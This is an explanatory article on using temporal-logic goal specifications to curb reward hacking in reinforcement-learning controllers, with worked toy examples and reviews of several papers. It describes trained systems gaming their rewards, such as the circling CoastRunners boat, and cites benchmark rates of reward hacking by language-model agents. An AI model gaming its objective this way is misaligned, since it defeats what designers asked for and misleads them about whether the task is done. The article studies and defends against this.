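# Adding goal-reaching specifications to reward functions in robotics and control

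## How a controller can score well without doing its task

Reinforcement learning trains controllers by trial and error, including controllers for robot arms, drones and walking machines. An engineer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what happens at each moment, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total score. The reward function is usually a proxy for the task, so a controller can score well without doing the task. One remedy is to also write the task as a goal-reaching specification, a formal requirement that the system reach a certain goal, often by a deadline and without entering forbidden states. Engineers can use the specification to build, correct or limit the reward, or as a separate check on the finished controller.

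The *state* is everything about the current situation that matters for the next decision, such as a boat's position, heading and speed. An *action* is what the controller does in response, such as turning the rudder or opening the throttle. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. After every action, the state changes and the reward function outputs a number, which may be zero or negative. The *return* is the sum of these numbers over a run (an "episode"), and the learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to raise the expected return.

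Later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so at γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 received 100 steps from now adds only about 0.37 to the return. This causes problems for goals that take many steps to reach, which are discussed in the section on a simulated lunar lander.

### The boat that did not race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives the standard example. In the computer game CoastRunners, players try to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

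The trained controller steered its boat in a wide circle in an isolated lagoon, timing its turns to knock over the same three targets whenever they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the controller still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

That is one anecdote about one game. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell it in *AI Finds A Way*, a catalogue of 26 surprising results from machine learning, and add that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different positions or there had been no lagoon. They conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without considering the environment it is used in. Giving points for collecting items along a path seems like a sensible way to encourage following the path, unless the items reappear after they are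 collected.

Why not pay only for finishing, then? Because the learner may never finish by accident, and without a first success it has nothing to learn from. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Winning is easy to detect, but so rare that a reward for winning alone gives no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which also goes up for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents simply camped on the early levels and killed monsters. Researchers at Google DeepMind (2020) describe the CoastRunners targets in the same terms, as a *shaping reward*: extra payments along the way that make a task easier to learn, and that in this case changed which policy was best. (Potential-based shaping avoids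 that change, as the section on model race cars explains.)

The general name for all this is *reward hacking*, or specification gaming. An early definition, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is a clever "easy" solution that formally maximises the objective while perverting the spirit of what the designer intended. Dharna and colleagues sort the cases into two kinds that overlap:

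- The reward itself is flawed. CoastRunners and NetHack belong here, and so does a StarCraft II experiment that rewarded damage to enemy units. Some of those units regrow their shields, and the trained players let them recover in order to damage them again.
- The environment has too few constraints. The reward may be perfectly reasonable, but the simulator has a gap in it. In a game of hide-and-seek on a playground with no outer boundary, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever.

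Designers usually fix a flawed reward by improving the reward, and a gap in the simulator by repairing the simulator. A goal-reaching specification mostly helps with flawed rewards. The runaway hiders exploited a gap in the simulator but still achieved their stated goal, so they would have satisfied a formal requirement to stay out of sight until the end of the game.

The problem persists in language-model agents, at rates that vary widely with the task. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut and judged 57.1% of their runs to be reward hacking. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, counted 38 exploit attempts in 2,912 trials, or 1.3%.

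### The same race in small numbers

A toy version of the race shows what a stated goal adds and how easy it is to state one too weakly. The race lasts at most 1,000 steps. Each lap of the lagoon takes 10 steps and earns 3 points. The finish line is 200 steps away, and crossing it earns 100 points and ends the race. Rewards are not discounted.

| What the boat does | Points | "Eventually finish" | "Finish within 250 steps" |
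|---|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for the line | 100 | met | met |
| Laps the lagoon for all 1,000 steps | 300 | broken | broken |
| Laps for 800 steps, then finishes | 240 + 100 = 340 | met | broken |
| Laps for 50 steps, then finishes | 15 + 100 = 115 | met | met |

On points alone, racing properly earns a third of what circling earns. Adding the requirement "eventually finish" rules out the boat that circles to the end. It does not rule out the boat that circles for 800 steps and comes in last at the final moment, and that course was the highest-scoring one all along. So a perfect learner would behave exactly the same with the requirement as without it. (An imperfect learner that had only ever discovered the lagoon would at least have to go and look for the finish line.)

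The specification "Finish within 250 steps" does change the answer. The boat must leave the lagoon by step 50, which leaves time for five laps, and it can score at most 115.

The designer could instead try to repair the reward. A bigger prize for finishing does not help, because for any prize P, circling first earns 240 + P, while finishing directly earns only P. A penalty for each step does work. At 0.4 points a step, the direct course nets 20, endless circling nets −100, and circling before a late finish nets −60. But 0.4 is suitable only because the lagoon yields 0.3 points a step. If another loop yielded 5 points per 10 steps, 800 steps of circling followed by a finish would net 100, against 20 for racing. The designer therefore has to know about the best loophole in advance to set the penalty, whereas the deadline works whichever loops exist.

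Setting the deadline requires knowing roughly how long the boat takes to race the course as intended. A deadline of 150 steps is too short for any policy to meet, and one of 900 gives the boat time for 70 laps before it heads for the finish.

### Safety and liveness

A boat that meets the deadline may still hit everything in its path. Ruling out collisions takes a different kind of requirement, a *safety property*, which states that something bad never happens. A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens, and reaching a goal is the standard example.

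A safety requirement or a liveness requirement alone can be met by a useless controller. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes two trivial designs: a robot that never moves, which is perfectly safe, and a robot that drives at full speed toward the goal and ignores all obstacles, which is perfectly live. Anyone who writes only safety requirements should expect a learner to tend toward staying still, especially if moving risks a penalty. The combined requirement, to reach a goal set and never enter a failure set on the way, is called *reach-avoid*.

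Liveness is usually harder to guarantee than safety. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a family of robot controllers avoids collisions even when obstacles move arbitrarily below a known top speed. Reaching a goal can't be guaranteed under the same assumption, because an obstacle that moves arbitrarily could block every new path the robot plans. A proof that the robot arrives therefore has to state how much obstruction the robot must cope with and whether other agents have conflicting goals (one robot's task may be to stay permanently in the spot another has to reach). It also has to define progress, since a robot sometimes has to drive away from its goal to get around something. A reward for getting closer to the goal has the same problem, because it penalises these necessary detours.

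Strictly speaking, a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Without a time limit, nobody can show that "eventually finish" has failed, because the boat might still finish later, but with a limit of 250 steps, the failure is clear once step 250 has passed. The deadline version still rules out the parked robot, which is why a designer wants liveness.

### Writing the requirement down

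"Finish the race" is clear enough between people, but a program needs something with exactly one meaning. *Temporal logic* supplies it. One starts from simple yes-or-no facts about the current state ("the robot is at its dock"), joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators about time. Three of these do most of the work:

- F, "eventually". F dock: at some point the robot is at its charging dock.
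- G, "always". G not-stairs: the robot is never on the stairs.
- U, "until". closed U over-tray: the gripper stays closed until it is over the tray, and it does get there.

The last clause of the third example is there because "until" requires its second condition to hold eventually. A reach-avoid requirement therefore fits in one short formula, not-stairs U dock. This formula doesn't constrain what the robot does after docking. If the robot has to stay docked, the operators can be nested as F G dock, which means that from some moment on the robot is always at the dock.

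*Signal temporal logic*, or STL, adapts this to measured quantities and clock time. Its basic formulas compare a number with a threshold, and its operators carry time bounds. For example, F[0,60] (distance to dock ≤ 0.1 m) requires the robot to come within ten centimetres of its dock at some point in the next 60 seconds. In the toy race, counting steps as time, the good requirement is F[0,250] finish and the weak one is plain F finish. STL also assigns each run a *robustness*, a number that measures how far the run satisfies or violates the formula. The section on a robot arm placing toast gives the rules for computing it.

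Tasks with several stages also require memory. A reward normally depends on the present state, which may not show what the robot has already done. A delivery robot in a corridor looks the same whether or not it has called at the post room. An *automaton*, a finite set of states with transitions between them, records how much of the specification the robot has fulfilled so far. For "collect the parcel, then deliver it", three states are enough: nothing done, parcel collected, parcel delivered. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot that has to keep visiting two offices. Its automaton also has three states and cycles through them as the robot visits one office and then the other. The robot meets the requirement if the automaton keeps returning to its starting state forever.

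The learner treats the pair (robot state, automaton state) as its state, which gives it exactly the memory the task requires. For the boat, the automaton could advance each time the boat passes the next gate, and finally when it reaches the finish. The boat would receive reward only for these advances. Hitting a target a second time would not advance the automaton, so the boat would earn no reward by hitting the same targets repeatedly in the lagoon.

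### Where a specification can enter

A formula affects behaviour only if someone connects it to the learning process or to the finished controller. There are several places to do that.

A specification can generate the reward, as it does in the gate-by-gate automaton and in a method that scores each complete run by its STL robustness. The designer no longer has to invent point values for targets, but the translation from specification to reward can also go wrong. Manganaris and colleagues describe an early method, from 2014, that turned a general type of automaton into rewards and worked well in practice. Later researchers proved that for some tasks and environments no reward of that form leads to the best strategy, and the field moved to other types of automaton. Most of the problems involved tasks that never end, like the office rounds. The translation is simpler for a goal that the robot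 must reach only once.

A less drastic option is to keep the hand-written reward and use the specification to *shape* it, adding reward for progress toward satisfying the formula. This helps the learner find the goal, but other rewards can still outweigh the added ones. A related option is to keep the reward's terms and adjust their *weights*. Many rewards are weighted sums of terms such as speed and energy use, so a program can monitor whether the goal is still within reach and raise the weight on progress when the goal is at risk of becoming unreachable. The controller in the next section works this way.

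The specification can also stand outside the reward as a *constraint*. The learner then looks for the highest return among policies that satisfy the formula, either always or with some minimum probability. This method produced the figure of 115 in the toy race, where lagoon points could not make up for a late finish. A constraint makes the search harder, and if it is too strict, there may be no policy that satisfies it. Some designs soften the constraint. For example, Manganaris and colleagues describe controllers for self-driving cars that plan under several STL constraints in order of priority and learn from expert behaviour how strictly to follow each one.

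Finally, engineers can apply the specification to a policy that has already been trained. Verification tries to prove that every run from a given set of starting states satisfies the formula. It gives the strongest assurance available, but it scales badly because many methods need a simplified model of the world, and that model grows rapidly as it is made more accurate. Falsification takes less computation. It searches for a run that breaks the formula, but if it finds none, such a run could still exist. A monitor can check the formula while the robot operates and, when the learned policy is about to miss the goal, switch to a *fallback policy*, a controller already known to reach it.

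A learner explores by trying actions, some of them bad, and a shaped reward does not block a bad action when the learner tries it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) presents a method that enforces the learner's STL requirements during training as well as afterwards, which matters most when training happens on a real machine. So far, the method has been tested only in simulation.

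## A controller that adjusts its reward when the goal is at risk

The weights in a reward function set how a controller trades one aim against another, such as keeping to the middle of a lane against steering gently. Engineers usually choose them once, for the conditions they expect. In *Assured Learning-enabled Autonomy*, Mustafa, Mazouchi and colleagues (2021) propose changing the weights while the system runs. Their example is a car that safely holds a desired speed until the friction of the road changes. If the weights and the desired speed stay the same, the car must either break a safety rule or fail to reach that speed. They therefore add a second layer of control, which they call *metacognitive*, above the learned controller. This layer predicts whether the system will keep meeting its requirements and, if not, gives the learned controller a different reward to optimise.

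### What changing one weight does

The effect of a weight is easiest to see in a system with a single number, x, the distance from a goal at zero. The system starts at x = 10, and each step adds the control action u, so x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k). The controller minimises the sum over all steps of x² + r·u², where r is the weight on effort. The specification is to come within 0.5 of the goal by step 10, written F[0,10] (|x| ≤ 0.5).

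For this system, the lowest possible cost from position x onward is exactly P·x², where P = (1 + √(1 + 4r))/2. The best action is u = −x/P, so each step removes the same fraction, 1/P, of the remaining distance.

| Weight r | Size of first action | Distance at step 10 | Steps to come within 0.5 | Total effort (sum of u²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 3.68 | 30 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 0.43 | 10 | 15.6 |
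| 1 | 6.18 | under 0.001 | 4 | 44.7 |

At r = 100 the controller minimizes its cost but reaches the goal 20 steps late. If a monitor predicts this and lowers r to 10, the system arrives on time, but the first push is nearly three times as hard and the total effort is about three times as large. Lowering r further to 1 saves another six steps, which the specification doesn't require, and raises the first push to 6.2, which might be more than a real motor can deliver. The sensible choice is the largest r that still meets the deadline, which is about 11.

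Even r = 11 uses a total effort of 14.9, whereas ten equal pushes of 0.95 would bring the system to exactly 0.5 at step 10 with a total effort of 9.0. No value of r produces equal pushes, because the cost function contains no deadline and its best controller always pushes in proportion to the distance. Retuning can only find controllers that are optimal for some version of the reward the designer wrote.

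### The two layers

The lower layer in Mustafa and colleagues minimises a larger version of the same cost. Writing s for the *setpoint*, the state the system should settle at, the cost at each moment is

(x − s)ᵀ Q (x − s) + uᵀ R u,

where x is now a list of measurements, and Q and R hold one weight for each measurement and each control. The learner minimises the total over time, with later costs discounted. The weights and the setpoint together form the *hyperparameters* θ, which the lower layer takes as given. It pays no attention to safety.

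Engineers run the system once under a fixed, stable controller with some random disturbance added, and record what happens. From that recording, the algorithm can compute the best controller for any admissible θ, so engineers can try a new reward without collecting more driving data.

The upper layer has a list of safety requirements in STL and one liveness requirement, F[0,tₛ] (‖x − s‖ ≤ ε), which requires the system to come within a tolerance ε of the setpoint s within the expected settling time tₛ. Each requirement has a robustness, or margin. For the liveness requirement, Mustafa and colleagues use ε − ‖x − s‖. The smallest margin, ξ, is positive only if all the margins are.

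From ξ they define a *fitness function*, which adds up how close the system will come to trouble from now on:

f = ∫ e^(−a(τ−t)) · 2 log(1 + 1/ξ(τ)) dτ,

where the integral runs over future times τ, and a sets how quickly later times lose importance. They intend the fitness to become infinite if any margin turns negative. A margin of 10 adds about 0.2 per unit of time, a margin of 1 adds 1.4 and a margin of 0.1 adds 4.8. Lower is therefore better, which is confusing, because the text describes a "drop" in fitness as the alarm. In the formula and in the simulation plots, danger makes the number go up.

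Nobody can run a car from every possible state to measure its fitness. Instead the upper layer uses the fact that the fitness now equals the penalty collected over the next short stretch plus the fitness at the end of that stretch. This lets it learn from a single trajectory, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function together with its own uncertainty. The layer then changes the reward only if two tests agree:

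- The learned fitness no longer predicts what happens. The layer adds up the prediction errors over a window of time and compares the total with a threshold.
- The new fitness function is unlike every function in a library of known safe ones.

The controller starts from the old θ and searches for the smallest change in the hyperparameters that makes the fitness resemble a safe case again. It uses safe Bayesian optimisation, which tries a few settings, each predicted with high confidence to score above a safety threshold.

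All of this depends on Mustafa and colleagues' explicit assumption that, in every circumstance, some admissible θ has an optimal controller that is feasible, meaning stable, safe and of finite cost. The designer also has to supply the range of admissible θ.

### How well the formulas capture the goal

The mathematics of the liveness requirement does not match its description. "Eventually within ε" concerns a whole stretch of time, but ξ uses only the margin at the present moment. A system 10 units from its setpoint with a tolerance of 0.5 has a margin of −9.5, so its fitness is infinite even if it is going to arrive early. Taken literally, the monitor requires the system to be near the setpoint at all times. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, describe the general difficulty that the robustness of a temporal formula depends on the history of the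 run, not only on the current state. Their method adds an automaton with a clock to the state.

Mustafa and colleagues also give a flawed proof that any feasible controller automatically meets the liveness requirement. They argue that if the total cost is finite, the distance from the setpoint must shrink to zero. But they discount later costs, so a car that stays at a constant distance forever also has a finite total cost.

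The paper's arithmetic contains another slip. The minimum of the individual margins ρᵢ has corners, so the paper replaces it with a smooth formula, −Σ log e^(−ρᵢ). As printed, this is just the sum of the margins. Margins of 3 and −1 would give +2, a positive score for a system that is breaking a rule. The usual smooth minimum, −log Σ e^(−ρᵢ), gives about −1.0 for the same pair. This looks like a misplaced logarithm, though a later lemma in the paper relies on the printed version.

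The controller's most consequential feature is that its hyperparameters θ deliberately include the setpoint, so the upper layer can move the goal. This is appropriate on an icy road, where the old speed is no longer safe and the car should aim for a lower one. But if the goal is a finish line, the controller could meet its specification by moving the finish line to its own position. Only the preference for small changes and the admissible range restrict such moves, so a designer with a fixed destination should leave the setpoint out of θ.

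### The lane change

The only experiment is a simulated lane change. A 1,300 kg car travels at 16 metres per second, and the controller sets the steering angle. The setpoint for the car's sideways position is 1 for the first four seconds and 3 afterwards. The STL rule requires the car to stay within 1 of the setpoint at all times.

With equal weights of 10 on all four measurements and a weight of 2 on steering, the car changed lanes properly. The experimenters then altered the car's dynamics at four seconds but kept the same weights, and the car wavered and left its lane. With the upper layer switched on, the search raised the weight on sideways position to 96.11 and cut the other three measurement weights to between 1 and 1.5 and the steering weight to 1. This made the ratio of the position weight to the steering weight about 19 times higher than before, and the car completed the manoeuvre.

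The simulation clearly shows that different weights can rescue a controller after the vehicle changes, but it covers one change in one scenario, and Mustafa and colleagues had already learned the fitness function offline. They report that the car violated no constraint. As written, the rule cannot be satisfied at the four-second mark, because no position is less than 1 from both 1 and 3, so the claim presumably refers to the edges of the lane. The simulation tested only this safety rule, not the liveness formula.

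### Would it have helped the boat?

Mustafa and colleagues remark that goal-reaching specifications "could have helped resolve the problem" of OpenAI's circling boat. This is a conjecture, because they did not test it on the boat race or anything like it.

In the toy race from the previous section, suppose the monitor checks "finish within 250 steps" and can change only w, the weight on lagoon points. For any positive w, lapping for 800 steps before finishing adds 240w to the score, so finishing late always scores higher than taking the direct course. At w = 0, early and late finishes score the same, so no setting of this weight reliably makes the boat finish on time.

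If the reward also contains a penalty for each step, retuning works fairly well. The monitor can start the penalty at zero and raise it until the boat finishes on time, which happens once the penalty exceeds the 0.3 points per step that the lagoon yields. If a loophole yielded more points per step, the monitor would keep raising the penalty, so nobody has to know about the loophole in advance. The learner must still find the finish line, and the reward must already contain a term that can lead it there.

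### Raising a price until the constraint holds

Engineers more often retune a weight automatically with a *Lagrange multiplier*, the standard tool of constrained reinforcement learning. They define a cost that counts violations and a limit d on it, and ask for the highest expected return J among policies whose expected cost J_C is at most d. The learner then maximises J − λ(J_C − d), an ordinary reward with a penalty, and after each round the algorithm updates the multiplier:

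λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d)).

λ rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls when the policy satisfies it with a margin. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violation.

In the toy race, let the cost be 1 for a late boat and 0 for a punctual one. The best late course earns 340 points and the best punctual one 115, so the boat changes its course once λ passes 225. The multiplier succeeds where the weight on lagoon points failed, because it penalizes lateness directly, whatever terms the reward contains. However, λ rises only when boats are late, so some boats must finish late before the learner changes course. Mustafa and colleagues' monitor is meant to act on a prediction, before anything has gone wrong.

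In *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, Ikemoto and Ushio (2022) applied a multiplier to STL requirements. Their simulated two-wheeled robot had to save fuel while satisfying a formula. One formula required it to visit each of two regions at least once in every stretch of about 100 steps. The other required it to reach either region within 450 steps and stay there for about 50. The learner received a separate reward for satisfying the formula, and the multiplier grew whenever the expected total of that reward fell below a threshold.

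Training on fuel and formula together from the start worked poorly. For "reach and stay", the formula reward stayed far below its threshold throughout the 600,000 training steps. For the repeated visits, it approached the threshold slowly, and by then the multiplier had grown so large that fuel hardly counted. The robot had too few successes to learn from, so Ikemoto and Ushio trained it on the formula alone for the first 300,000 steps and then added fuel. With this change, the robot came near the threshold for both formulas.

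The robot also needed a memory, because whether it should hurry to a region depends on when it was last there. Storing the last 100 states took 300 numbers, and the learner made no progress with that input. Replacing the history with one value per region, recording how recently the robot had been there, cut the input to five numbers. The multiplier still only enforces a threshold, chosen by the designer, on an average reward. Success rates rose along with that reward, but the threshold doesn't correspond to any particular probability of satisfying the formula.

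### Goals that no weights can meet

Sometimes no controller can reach the goal. If the system in the single-weight example can move by at most 0.9 per step, ten steps bring it from 10 to 1.0, and no choice of r gets it within 0.5 in time. Mustafa and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption or resolve them by moving the setpoint. A Lagrange multiplier has no built-in way to handle them. The constraint stays violated, so λ keeps rising until the penalty outweighs everything else in the reward.

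One precaution is to cap the multiplier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that keeps adjusting the multiplier after deployment but limits it to the largest tested value at which the average return stays above 75 percent of the return with no penalty. This ceiling ranged from 1 to 30 across five simulated environments. It protects the rest of the task but can leave the constraint unmet, so an operator should treat a multiplier stuck at its ceiling as a warning that the goal may be impossible.

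In other cases a good policy exists, but no linear combination of the rewards can induce it, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show with a simple constrained task in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The same happens in the toy race if the organisers tolerate 10 percent late finishes. The best policy is then a mixture that finishes late in one race out of ten and averages 137.5 points. But finishing late every time scores highest when λ is below 225, and never finishing late scores highest when it is above. At exactly 225 every mixture scores the same, so the reward does not favour the one-in-ten mixture.

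Continually updating the multiplier avoids this problem. With K = 20, a round of late races adds 18 to λ and a round of punctual ones subtracts 2. If λ starts at zero and the boat fully relearns its course between rounds, the boat is late for the first 13 rounds. After that, λ hovers around 225 and the boat is late in one round out of ten, the permitted rate. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues include the multipliers in the state given to the policy, keep updating them while the policy runs, and prove that the resulting actions follow the best policy. Alternating between good and bad policies is acceptable for a race that allows 10 percent lateness, but not for a robot that must arrive every time.

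### Alarms that come too late

A goal can become unreachable before a monitor reacts. Suppose the single-number system can move by at most 1 per step and starts at r = 100. After three steps it is at 7.41, and seven more steps at full speed would still bring it to 0.41. After four steps it is at 6.70, and the remaining six can bring it only to 0.70, which misses the goal. The monitor therefore has to act by step 3, although the deadline is step 10 and nothing has visibly gone wrong. Checking whether the goal is still reachable from the current state would catch this, but it requires knowing how fast the system can move.

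Mustafa and colleagues' alarm takes time to go off because it adds up prediction errors over a window, so that a single odd measurement won't trigger it. After a change in the system, the upper layer also needs a fresh and varied recording before it can evaluate new weights. At 16 metres per second, the car travels 32 metres under the old controller during a two-second recording. The paper doesn't report the delay between the change in the car and the new weights, which is probably the number an engineer would most want.

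### Two layers learning at once

When the upper layer changes the weights, the lower layer adapts its behaviour, which can lead the upper layer to change the weights again, and the two can keep reacting to each other without settling. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed this with ordinary Lagrange multipliers in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. Violations overshot the limit or oscillated around it, sometimes throughout training.

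Stooke and colleagues explain the swings using control theory. The standard update adds up past violations, which makes it an *integral* controller, and a badly tuned integral controller overshoots because it keeps reacting to past errors. The multiplier therefore peaks after the violations do and stays high after the policy is safe. Raising the update speed K removed the swings but lowered the return, because the multiplier then jumped between extremes. They instead added a term proportional to the current violation, which damps the swings, and another that responds to a rising cost before it passes the limit. In their simulations, this kept violations down without lowering the return.

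It is less certain how much the repair helps in general. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports no significant difference between the repaired and the ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In one simulated driving task, the repaired version had a mean safety cost of 13.7 during training, but the worst tenth of runs had costs of at least 48 and the worst hundredth at least 83. With no constraint, the corresponding figures were 19.9, 52 and 68. The average can therefore improve while the worst hundredth of runs gets worse. Oscillation was still a problem when *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) introduced another controller for the multiplier, which was tested only in simulation.

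The other obvious remedy is to slow down the upper layer. Existing convergence proofs for multipliers assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. As Stooke and colleagues point out, this implies that the learner may go through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but much less so on a road. Mustafa and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping the upper layer idle until both of its tests fail, and by computing the lower layer's controller to convergence for each θ. Their convergence theorem covers only that computation, with θ held fixed, and assumes that engineers already have a stabilising controller to collect the data. They do not prove that the repeated cycle of alarm, search and new controller converges, and their lane-change example contains only one such cycle.

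## A robot arm placing toast: a temporal-logic formula as the reward

Unlike Mustafa and colleagues, who kept the designer's reward and changed its weights, Li, Vasile and Belta replaced the reward with the formula itself in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2017). Their Baxter robot learned to put a slice of bread in a toaster with the robustness of each attempt as its only reward. They give reward hacking as their motive and cite OpenAI's boat, which circled to collect target points, something a reward consisting of the formula alone doesn't offer.

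### From a formula to a score

Li and colleagues wrote their tasks in *truncated linear temporal logic* (TLTL), which they designed for robots. Its basic statements compare a function of the state with a constant, such as "the hand is less than 0.05 from the goal". Its operators include F, G, U, X ("at the next step") and T ("then"). "Truncated" means a formula applies to a run of finite length.

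Unlike STL, TLTL doesn't need time bounds. In Li and colleagues' example of a robot putting a beer in a fridge, a designer using STL would have to decide how long each part of the job may take, and a bound too tight for the robot's motors would make the task impossible. In TLTL the only deadline is the end of the run, so in the toy boat race "eventually finish" again allows 800 steps of circling, although circling gains the boat nothing without lagoon points.

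A program computes the robustness of a formula from the inside out:

- For "distance < c", it is c minus the distance.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- F takes the largest value over time, and G takes the smallest.

Suppose an arm must come within 0.05 of a goal at some point and always stay more than 0.10 from an obstacle. One run has three steps:

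| Step | Distance to goal | Goal margin | Clearance from obstacle | Clearance margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The score for "eventually at goal" is the best goal margin in the run, 0.03, and the score for "always clear" is the worst clearance margin, 0.02. The whole formula's score is the smaller of the two, 0.02. Because that is positive, the run satisfies the formula.

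Taking the minimum stops the learner from trading one requirement against another. If the arm lands exactly on the goal but passes the obstacle at 0.08, its goal margin is 0.05 and its obstacle margin is −0.02, so it scores −0.02. Adding the margins would give +0.03.

### What the minimum hides

The same rule also means that some improvements don't raise the total. If the arm in the table improves its last step and lands exactly on the goal, "eventually at goal" rises to 0.05 but the total stays at 0.02. This matters more early in training. An arm whose closest approach to the goal is 0.35 scores −0.30 whether it keeps well clear of the obstacle or touches it, so learning to avoid the obstacle doesn't raise its score.

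Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because the learner always works on the requirement it is currently furthest from meeting. They acknowledge that it also makes the score sensitive to units. Their gripper's position runs from 0 to 100, so a gripper 10 units short of open would have a margin of −10, which would hide every error in distance. They therefore rescaled the gripper's margins by hand.

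Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call the hiding effect the shadowing problem and propose a different rule for "and". When all the margins are positive, their rule is a weighted average,

Σ ρᵢ·e^(−νzᵢ) / Σ e^(−νzᵢ), with zᵢ = (ρᵢ − ρₘᵢₙ)/ρₘᵢₙ,

where the ρᵢ are the margins and ρₘᵢₙ is the smallest of them. The smallest margin gets the most weight, and a larger ν brings the result closer to the plain minimum. A companion formula covers negative margins, and the score always has the correct sign. If two equal margins are both negative, a small improvement in either one now raises the score by half as much.

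Oddly, the new rule can lower a run's score for landing exactly on the goal. With ν = 3, the value Varnai and Dimarogonas use in their simulations, the run in the table scores 0.0218, but it would score 0.0203 if it landed exactly on the goal. They show that a rule cannot avoid some drop of this kind if it has all the properties they want, including the correct sign, smoothness and credit for partial progress.

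They tested the rule on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two nearby regions, with 25 training runs for each setting. The new rule met the task 20 to 25 percent faster than the minimum. But when the robot had no extra guidance toward the regions, only 60 percent of runs found a workable solution, compared with 84 percent for the minimum. With even weak guidance, both reached 100 percent. So in this one task, the minimum was slower but more reliable without guidance. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) also treats credit for partial progress as a desirable property, which three of the metrics it compares lack.

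### One score for a hundred movements

Li and colleagues trained their robots with *relative entropy policy search*. The policy is a list of commands for each time step, with some feedback from the robot's state and some random variation. The robot performs a batch of runs, and each run gets a weight proportional to e^(R/η), where R is the run's robustness. The new commands are the weighted average of those in the batch. The algorithm chooses η so that the policy doesn't change too much at once. With η = 0.1, three runs with robustness 0.02, −0.10 and −0.30 get weights of 75, 22 and 3 percent.

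The weakness is that each run gets only one score, at the end, so the algorithm can't tell which movement caused a bad score. The toast policy sets eight commands at each of 100 steps, or about 800 numbers, and the whole training produced 800 scores.

The first tests used a simulated three-joint arm moving in a plane. In one task, it had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the other, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any, while avoiding three obstacles. Li and colleagues compared the TLTL reward with two hand-made ones. The discrete reward gave 5 points at the goal and −2 for hitting an obstacle. The continuous reward subtracted the distance to the goal and added the distances to the obstacles, with weights they chose by a systematic search.

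Over four random seeds, TLTL gave the best results in both tasks. The continuous reward came close in the first task, but TLTL led by a wide margin in the second. There, the arm learned nothing useful from the discrete reward because it rarely earned any points. But Li and colleagues scored every policy by its TLTL robustness, which only the TLTL learner had trained on. They did so because returns on different scales can't be compared, but this choice favours their method.

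### The toaster

The formula for the toast task has four parts:

- G not-(table or toaster): the hand never hits the table or the toaster.
- F slot: the hand eventually reaches the slot.
- closed U slot: the gripper stays closed until then.
- G (slot ⇒ X G open): once the hand has reached the slot, the gripper is open from the next step on.

The robot had to learn both how to move and when to release the toast. Each run lasted 100 steps, or about six seconds, and training took 80 rounds of 10 runs, or about 80 minutes of motion. The TLTL policy succeeded in all 10 test trials. The policy trained on a hand-made reward failed to learn the task because it never got the timing of the gripper right.

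That reward was a weighted sum of three terms: the distance to the slot, the distance from the toaster and an error in the gripper's position. Li and colleagues blame the weights, which they tuned by hand because an exhaustive search on a real robot would take too long. The gripper term may also have made learning harder. It penalised an open gripper until the hand came within 0.03 of the slot, and a closed one from then on. A hand that arrived with its gripper closed therefore went from no gripper penalty to the largest one. Until the learner discovered that it should open the gripper there, it could score better by stopping just short. The formula's perfect record shows that it worked, but a comparison with one hand-tuned reward gives little evidence of how a better hand-made one would have done.

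The successful arm shook slightly because the formula put no limit on joint effort. The formula also covers only the hand and the gripper, not the bread, so a robot that dropped the slice on the way, or never held one, could still get a perfect score.

### Histories and averages

Robustness depends on the history of a run, so it doesn't suit the many learning algorithms that update after every step. In the table, the arm's position at step 3 is the same whether or not it hit the obstacle at step 2, but the collision changes the score. Relative entropy policy search avoids this problem by updating only after the run ends, but the designer is then restricted to algorithms that do the same.

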